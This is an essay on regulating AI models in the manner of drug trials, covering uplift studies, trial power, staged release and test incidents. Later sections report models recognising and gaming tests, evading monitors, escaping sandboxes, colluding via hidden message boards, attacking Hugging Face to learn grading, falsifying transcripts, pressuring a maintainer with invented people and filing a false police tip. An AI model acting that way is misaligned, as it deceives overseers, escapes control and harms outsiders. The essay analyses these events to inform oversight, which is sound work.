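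The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. That is false when some users look for failures, which patients rarely do with a drug. A trick of wording might defeat a model's safeguards every time but turn up by accident in only one of every 10 million ordinary requests. Three thousand random tests would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. A determined person who learns from each refusal might find it in an afternoon and post it online, and the model would then fail for anyone who used the trick.

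For safeguards, then, the effort an attacker needs would be a better endpoint than an average failure rate. Britain's institute took six hours to beat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and a regulator could require safeguards to withstand a team of stated skill for a stated number of hours. The result would still depend on which attacks the team thought to try. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the bank stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also mention that a model might behave better in tests than in use.

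### What benefit would count?

According to the FDA, showing that a drug works is a major part of the time and cost of developing it. Proposals to regulate AI models like drugs rarely include an equivalent requirement. Even Marcus, who wanted companies to show a benefit, did not tell senators how to measure it.

A regulator that measured only danger might favour a chatbot that refuses every request. For drugs, the FDA guidance advises against a single score for overall usefulness, because a drug that does almost nothing but has few side effects could score the same as one that works.

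Benefits are easiest to define for particular uses. A hospital could compare how many serious illnesses its doctors miss with and without a model. A software company could count the security flaws in its finished code, which would be more informative than counting the lines its programmers write.

Endpoints are harder to choose for general-purpose models. A drug needs only one proven use to reach the American market, and doctors may then prescribe it for others. If AI law copied this rule, a developer could prove that its model translates recipes well and then sell it for everything else. Regulators could instead require evidence for every use, but nobody could list them all.

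Efficacy tests make most sense for uses of AI in which the customer is a poor judge of the result. Most products are sold without an efficacy rule, and buyers decide whether they are any good. That works for a chatbot that drafts emails, because the user can read the email. It works less well for medical advice or computer code, where a mistake may stay hidden for months. The diabetics who wrote thank-you letters for Banbar, for example, wrongly believed that it was working.

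### Finding danger without proving safety

Defenders of today's evaluations usually argue that testing can reveal a danger even if it can never show that a model is safe. The AI Safety Institute took this position in 2024, describing evaluations as an "early warning system" and itself as a secondary check.

An example shows why the two tasks are so unequal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that testers would discover the ability 60 per cent of the time if it were there. If they discover it, they know the model has it. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has it falls only to about 4 per cent. In practice nobody knows the testers' detection rate either, so it is hard to say how reassuring a clean result should be.

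Warnings can change what companies do, as when OpenAI revised GPT-5.5's safeguards after the British institute broke them. The institute had demonstrated the failure directly, so nobody had to argue about whether a surrogate measure predicted it. A high score on a biology exam is a weaker warning, because most of the steps between the score and an epidemic are still guesswork.

Low scores can sometimes be reassuring. If a certain attack requires a model to understand microbiology, a model that doesn't understand it can't help much, and testers don't need to know anything about the later steps in the chain. Statisticians have a related idea called causal necessity, which means that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. The argument from low scores applied to the models of 2021, which failed nearly all of the British institute's microbiology questions. It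 no longer applies to a model like GPT-5.5, a version of which outscored SecureBio's human experts. Its developer has to rely instead on safeguards, the protection attackers are best at getting around.

Early warning is also a lower standard than the one in drug law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if the results "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A regulator that applied this rule to the risk of a catastrophe would probably have to refuse every frontier model, because no existing test could remove doubt about that risk.

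A more practical ground for refusal in the same regulations is that the firm has not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". An AI regulator could enforce a rule like that without first settling what the tests must measure.

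## Populations and comparison groups: randomised trials of AI assistance

After choosing an endpoint, a trial's designers must decide whom to measure it in. A drug company enrols patients with the disease its drug targets, so the results apply, at least roughly, to the people who will later take the drug. Trials often leave out the very old and the very ill, so the match is imperfect, but doctors know who is missing and can allow for it.

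Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI model has no defined group of intended users. The same model might help a pensioner with a tax form, a teenager with an essay and a virologist with an experiment, and a regulator would learn little about any of them from an average over the three. The people who matter most for misuse, such as would-be terrorists, will not volunteer for a trial. Drug side effects harm patients who took the drug, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

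Average effects are also a poor guide to how a model affects rare individuals. Suppose that one novice in a thousand has the talent and patience to turn a model's advice into something dangerous. A trial that gives the model to 77 novices has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Even if it included one, the average effect could be close to zero while the effect on that person was large.

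### How an uplift trial works

Human uplift trials are the closest AI equivalent of clinical trials. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose which of them may use an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. As in the streptomycin trial, random assignment keeps the groups similar. If volunteers chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the AI group and make the model look more useful than it is.

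Researchers can't blind the volunteers, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who know they have AI may try harder or rely on it too much. But researchers can keep scorers from knowing which group produced the work, as they do in the better trials.

The comparison group usually has ordinary internet search, since an attacker would have that anyway. Without such a group, researchers would credit the model with information that participants could have found through a search engine. Early research by Britain's AI Safety Institute found that search and language models often gave users about the same level of information, though models could sometimes add coaching and advice on what had gone wrong.

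This comparator is getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI and that websites carry AI-written text. If researchers leave the AI answers in, the control group gets some of the treatment and the measured uplift shrinks, but the result is closer to what one more model would add now. Blocking the AI answers shows what AI adds in total, but it compares the model with a version of the internet that is disappearing.

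Some developers compare their model with another model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of its model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning work with a dangerous virus. This comparison is sensible if an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead, but it can't show how much help either model adds beyond a search engine. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The small sample and one extreme result, which Reflection cited as limits, are good reasons to conclude very little and don't support a finding that both models are harmless.

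Comparing each model only with the previous one also risks drift, as with medical devices. If every model helped attackers 10 per cent more than the last, each developer could truthfully report a small difference, but after ten releases the help would have grown by a factor of 2.6. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every trial to include a group that works without AI.

### Plans on paper

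In most early trials, participants wrote plans, which is cheap and fairly safe. The research organisation RAND published one such trial in early 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in 64 per cent of such trials).

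About a week later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Both studies are now out of date, since the models they tested are several generations old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, found notable uplift when novices used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Opus 4. Some trials from this period had as few as eight to ten participants. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written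 virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was far larger and looks more like the trials drug regulators review. It produced 527 usable entries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In three of the four fields, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. Some planned with search alone, some with an unreleased Amazon model, and some with search on the first day and the model on the second. The researchers tried to balance the groups for earlier experience with AI. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether the participant had used a model.

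Amazon also set a threshold for uplift. The model had to improve some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with it and for people who used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met that threshold. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and repeated the tests, and the model no longer crossed the threshold. This process is close to what approval regulation would demand, except that Amazon set the threshold and judged the result itself.

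Experts rated the model's instruction as good as a specialist teacher's in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the field, but in three fields the plans did not measurably improve.

### At a desk and at a laboratory bench

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices with models from about the same period, mid-2025, and got very different results.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and about 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI were right a little over three times as often, which is a large effect. In the abstract, the researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but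 that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored slightly above experts who had only the internet.

The design is weaker than the confidence interval suggests. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds, but most did only one task, and all their tasks involved coding or long problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the remaining tasks, alternating between AI and no AI from task to task. The results on six of the eight sets of problems therefore depend on how those ten people happened to work, even though each supplied many data points.

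*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the other study, tested novices in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal, a stocked laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

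The researchers borrowed several methods from drug trials. They registered the main outcome before the trial, based their statistical plan on the addendum to the E9 guidance that drug companies use, and mixed coded samples from both groups so that assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, because participants had not had enough material to reach the original mark.

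Participants succeeded if they completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also compatible with no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

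The two studies used overlapping sets of models, so the difference in their results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. A model can write an answer by itself, and in Zhang's study the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, a person still had to notice bad advice, handle the equipment and keep cells alive for weeks. A regulator who had only the written scores, which are surrogate endpoints, would have expected much more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

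### How many people a trial needs

Specialists had also expected higher success rates. Before the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. Hardly anyone in either group succeeded, so the trial had much less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect.

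For a simple success-or-failure outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, the difference squared is 0.01, and n = 7.84 × 17.5, or about 140 people per group. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 430 per group.

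Few studies are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, programming, medicine and other fields. The median study had 110 participants, or about 55 per group in a two-group trial. The table shows a trial's chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent at various group sizes.

| People per group | A study of about this size | Chance of detecting the rise |
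|---|---|---|
| 10 | The smallest company trials | About 1 in 10, at best |
| 25 | OpenAI's trial, experts only | About 20% |
| 55 | The median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews | About 43% |
| 76 | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | About 55% |
| 140 | – | 80% |

The formula overstates how well the smallest trials can detect an effect. But many of these studies scored plans on a scale, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. With ten people per group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large but not absurd. So a tiny trial can detect a very large improvement in written plans, as Anthropic's seem to have done, but will usually miss a moderate one.

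### What a null result can show

In a drug trial, the company has to show a difference between its product and the comparator. A trial that is too small usually fails to do this, and the drug stays off the market, so the company has a reason to enrol enough patients. In a trial of dangerous uplift, by contrast, the developer hopes to find no difference, and testing very few people is the easiest way to get that result.

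Strict statistical rules can make a test more likely to miss a dangerous model. Amazon corrected its results for the number of comparisons it made and required uplift in two different study designs. Both rules reduce false alarms, which suits a drug regulator because a false alarm in a drug trial can mean approving a useless pill. In a test for danger, a false alarm only adds unnecessary safeguards, while a miss means releasing a dangerous model, so a regulator might prefer looser rules.

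A better requirement would be for the developer to rule out a rise in the success rate above an agreed limit. Drug researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one. The developer would pass only if the whole confidence interval lay below the limit, so a tiny trial with a wide interval would fail. If the true success rate were 5 per cent with or without AI, about 75 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of ten percentage points. Ruling out a rise of five points would take about 300 per group.

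By that standard, Active Site's trial was better than its low power suggests. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the upper limit of the difference at about seven percentage points, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a rise of ten points for those novices, tasks and models. It can't rule out that AI doubled a very low success rate, and it provides little evidence about a person who works for a year instead of eight weeks.

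Some researchers reject the pursuit of statistical power altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because these studies do not currently inform a "go/no-go" decision and a rich description of how people use the model is more useful than a yes or no. That is reasonable while testing is voluntary. Approval regulation, however, would require a go/no-go decision, and a regulator who refused a licence based on a description of how ten people used a model would have trouble defending the refusal in court.

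The two approaches can work together, as a later analysis of the Active Site trial shows. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, lack of practical skill was less of a barrier than it had seemed, and the models' bad advice was more of one.

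### How fast the results age

Developers can fix bad advice from models, and apparently they have. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their analysis appeared in November 2026, less than nine months after the trial's results.

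The results were already becoming dated when they came out. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched during the trial. Participants could switch to new models from the three companies in the trial as they appeared, but the newest, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only four days before the end. It was six months old by the time Hong and colleagues published. One remedy that Paskov and colleagues discuss is to freeze one model version for the whole trial. This would make it clearer which model produced the effect, but the model would be even older by publication.

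If a model is found to give dangerous help, its more capable successors will probably do so too unless somebody adds safeguards, but a finding that it gives no such help may not hold for the next release.

METR's author does not think it feasible to run a laboratory trial for every model, and instead proposes running one about every six months with several models at once. Quicker question sets would be used in between, and each trial would help check how to interpret their results. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a leading AI company, and most of the cost was fixed, so adding a model would be cheap. Experienced staff are scarcer than money, and the trial took a team of four more than a year.

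This plan allows release before the trial, so it works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after bad results. The author accepts that it fails for irreversible releases, which would include published weights. It also leaves up to six months in which a model could pass a threshold that the previous trial did not test.

### A trial with a real population

When an AI product is meant for a particular group of people, researchers can run a study much closer to a drug trial. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied an AI tutor built into courses at a large American public university. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The students were the tutor's intended users, the work was their normal coursework, and the outcome was their final grade.

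The tutor seems to have lowered students' grades and participation. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, but this was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to university.

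If whole classes got the tutor together, as the comparison between sections suggests, the effective sample is smaller than the number of students, because classmates share a teacher and an exam and their grades tend to be correlated. With about 79 students per instructor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates' grades, 2,379 students provide about as much information as 485 unrelated ones.

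Even so, a university could act on this result. It knows whom the trial covered, what those students would have done without the tutor, and which of them lost most. The people at risk were in the trial, so the researchers could measure the harm directly. The result applies to this tutor in courses like these, much as a drug's approval applies to the uses on its label. It provides little evidence about what the underlying model does for programmers or patients, and those uses would need their own trials.

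### What researchers cannot ask people to do

Researchers cannot run the equivalent trial for a biological attack because the outcome being measured would be a crime. They use proxy tasks and proxy participants instead, and both weaken the evidence.

Active Site's tasks used harmless materials and were designed so that the products of one could not be used in the next, which prevented participants from assembling anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and advisers on virology and national security decided whether the results were safe to publish. These precautions also made the work easier, because participants did not have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Amazon's participants covered more of the process but only on paper, so the experts could only estimate whether the plans would have worked.

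Paid students are imperfect proxies for terrorists. A student may lose interest after a few weeks, while a fanatic might keep going for years. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can greatly change participants' performance. Most participants in Zhang's written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to excel. Students may also use AI less cleverly than a determined attacker would. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

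Comparing two groups only partly answers the objection that volunteers lack motivation, even though low motivation affects both groups. If persistence matters more for people with AI, because they need time to learn to use it well, a trial with poorly motivated volunteers will understate the uplift. Leaving out the purchase of supplies, on the other hand, probably overstates success in both groups. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a simple adjustment can't correct for them.

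Forecasters have used their judgment to estimate what trial results imply about real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. This convergence does not show that the forecasts were accurate, but the trial evidently contributed to it despite being imperfect.

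Secrecy is another limitation. Three of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and published studies often omit details of the method. Zhang and colleagues published their results but left out operational detail, arguing that withholding the results would make it harder to design protections. A regulator could ease this problem by reading the full data in confidence and publishing only its conclusions, as the FDA does with trade secrets.

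Perhaps the best objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts need much less help to become dangerous, so a model may be able to help them do serious harm before it can guide a beginner through every step. METR's author agrees that trials with experts are necessary and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but expects them to be much harder than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and an ethics board would be right to worry more about what a team of skilled biologists might produce.

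## Trial phases and staged release

Drug researchers limit the harm from unknown risks by starting with a few people and adding more only as the evidence of safety grows. AI companies sometimes do something similar, called staged release, giving a model to a small group first and larger groups later. Whether a staged release counts as a trial depends mostly on what the company decides before the first group gets access.

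A common design for early cancer trials shows how much researchers can settle in advance. They give three patients a low dose. If nobody has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient has one, three more take the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if all three of them are fine. If two or more patients at the same dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising it. When a dose would harm a fraction p of patients, the chance that the researchers go higher is

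(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

Under the 3+3 rule used in early drug trials, the chance of moving to a higher dose is about 91 per cent if the current dose harms one patient in ten, 49 per cent if it harms three in ten, and 17 per cent if it harms half. The rule is crude, but researchers choose it before anyone takes the drug, so they can't easily relax it just because early results are exciting or a rival is catching up.

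To work like the phases of a drug trial, a staged release would need a question chosen in advance, a way to collect data from the people who get the product, a rule for stopping, and a rule for widening access.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

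A drug trial increases the number of patients from phase to phase. OpenAI released successively larger versions of the model to everyone, which is more like giving the general public increasing doses of a drug. It also published the weights each time, so it could not have withdrawn a version if people had misused it.

OpenAI collected some data through outside researchers, who studied how believable readers found the text, whether extremists could use the model and how well software could detect its writing. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. But it had not said how much misuse would make it stop, or what finding would justify publishing the next larger version. It also did not fully control the timing, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

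GPT-2 was so weak by later standards that almost any release plan would probably have ended well. The good outcome is therefore poor evidence for staged release.

### Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, because the model was very good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to a group of companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could test it against their own products first. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing.

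The programmer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks but announced no plan for a commercial release.

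This restricted release was a sensible precaution. It was closer to the way security researchers handle a single flaw, telling the software's maker privately and allowing time for a fix before they publish, and had little in common with a drug trial. The aim was to protect other people's software, and the partners' results mostly showed how many flaws the model could find. The results could not show what criminals would do with the model, because Anthropic had kept criminals from using it.

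Anthropic widened access nine weeks later, but with different models. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions, to trusted partners. After the next pair of models came out in September, another page on the site, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, still listed Mythos Preview as available only to Glasswing partners. So Anthropic never widened access to the version its partners had tried.

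| | Early cancer trial | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set in advance | What dose can patients tolerate? | Broadly, would people misuse it? | None about how the public would use it |
| Data | Side effects in every patient | Outside studies and a watch for misuse | Flaws that partners found |
| Rule for stopping | Two severe reactions at one dose | None published | None apparent |
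| Rule for widening | No severe reactions in three patients, or one in six | OpenAI's judgement | None apparent |

Anthropic could have made the restriction more like a trial by promising, for example, to widen access once partners had fixed 90% of the critical flaws they found, and to suspend access if an outsider got in through a partner's account. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the US government had requested, would have needed similar rules to count as a trial.

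Even with good rules, the results of a restricted release might not apply to the next stage. In a drug trial, Phase II and Phase III patients have the same disease, but the first users of a dangerous AI model are usually people the company trusts. The people it worries about get access only when the release widens. A year without misuse among Glasswing's partners would therefore be weak evidence about how much misuse would follow a public release.

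### Models that recognise a test

Patients who know they are in a drug trial may behave differently because of it, which is one reason for giving some of them a placebo. Their knowledge does not change how the liver processes the drug. In an AI model, however, all behavior depends on the text and files it receives, and these may contain clues that it is being tested.

In 2025 researchers found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones, and some generated remarks during tests that they were probably being tested. Detecting a test makes the results misleading if it leads a model to behave better than it would in use.

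As before, a clean record in 3,000 independent tests rules out a failure rate above about one in 1,000. But if the model recognises nine in ten of those tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 300 are informative. The tester would not know which 300 they were, and they would rule out only failure rates above about one in 100.

Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked several properties that make models easier to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An earlier paper from May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how audits before release, monitoring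 during use and investigations afterwards might become harder.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the December figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. The institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

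AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated test environments while another program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. However, the model refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs across all environments. If it refused equally often in the weakest one, it got out unnoticed in about one run in six there. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the program caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measured what models can do when told to escape, and the report has no figures on how often they try to in ordinary use.

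The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. This weakens both the testing before a staged release and the data collection during it. If the company's monitors miss an agent's bad behaviour with the first group of users, the company will see a clean record and widen access.

Conversely, models can mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

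The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. The cases do show that a model that behaves well only when it thinks the stakes are real can still do damage after a long run of artificial tests.

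### Tests that harmed outsiders

Anthropic had started looking for these cases because of a worse one at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

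OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Their main aim, according to METR, was to find out how the exercises were marked. Most had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but reasoned that the marking program would reject it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they got the answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

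Impossible exercises seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. A badly designed drug trial does not make its patients more dangerous, but a badly designed test may make an agent more dangerous, because an agent that cannot finish its task may keep looking for another way.

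A small first stage would probably have missed the problem. If each agent, working alone, has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a route out of its test environment, the chance that at least one finds it is about 1 per cent among ten agents and about 70 per cent among 1,200. If the agents can communicate, one discovery is enough for all of them. Drug researchers can usually assume that one patient's reaction does not depend on how many others are taking the drug. But METR found that the agents reached goals together that they could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents may not predict what a large group will do.

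The agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. In a clinical trial, nurses and instruments keep the records of what happens to patients, which the drug cannot alter.

OpenAI had warnings but no rule requiring it to stop testing in response. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some unauthorised internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the response did not know the extent of the agents' communication. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in. OpenAI connected the alarm to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on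 21 July. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

Britain's institute then found that one of its own tests had gone wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

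Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Claude Mythos 5. That is about 21 per cent of the model's 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates come from an unusual test in which safeguards were off and some instructions wrongly made the task look impossible. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. The behaviour had begun three days before the institute's general security monitoring detected it. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

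Tests unrelated to hacking can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and less serious than the earlier break-ins.

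One case illustrates what "minimal" can include. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while making up and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. If the filter had let it through, a detective might have spent a day on it, or the victim's family might have heard there was news.

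### Permission to run a test

American drug law requires a firm to clear FDA review before its first human trial because a trial can injure people long before the drug is ready to sell. The main purpose is to protect volunteers, who have agreed to take part. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in AI tests, so in this respect the case for advance review is stronger for risky AI tests than for drug trials.

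A licence that applied only to releases would have done nothing to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Drug law avoids this gap because its first checkpoint comes when people are first exposed to the drug, whatever the firm plans to do with it afterwards.

Judging by the July incidents, an AI test protocol should require the tester to list and check every route to the internet, tell the model which systems are off limits, make sure the exercises are solvable, and have a monitor that can end a run in progress. The protocol should also state which events stop all testing and who has to agree before testing restarts. Under such a protocol, OpenAI would have had to explain the July crash to somebody before continuing, and that conversation might have revealed the May observations.

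Such a rule would delay testing. The FDA takes up to 30 days to review a trial, and AISI has sometimes had only three working days with a model. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by approving a test facility and a type of test once, then letting the tester use both for new models. Tighter controls also make tests less realistic. A hacking test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model, and AISI had allowed access to make its test realistic.

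AISI's response came closer to a clinical hold than either staged release did. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had met these conditions and could resume most of its work. AISI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. Governments that require permission for dangerous tests should require it of their own testers too.

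Anthropic has automated part of a stopping rule. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than a committee, but it stops only that run, so somebody still has to decide whether the other runs should continue.

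### Watching a product after release

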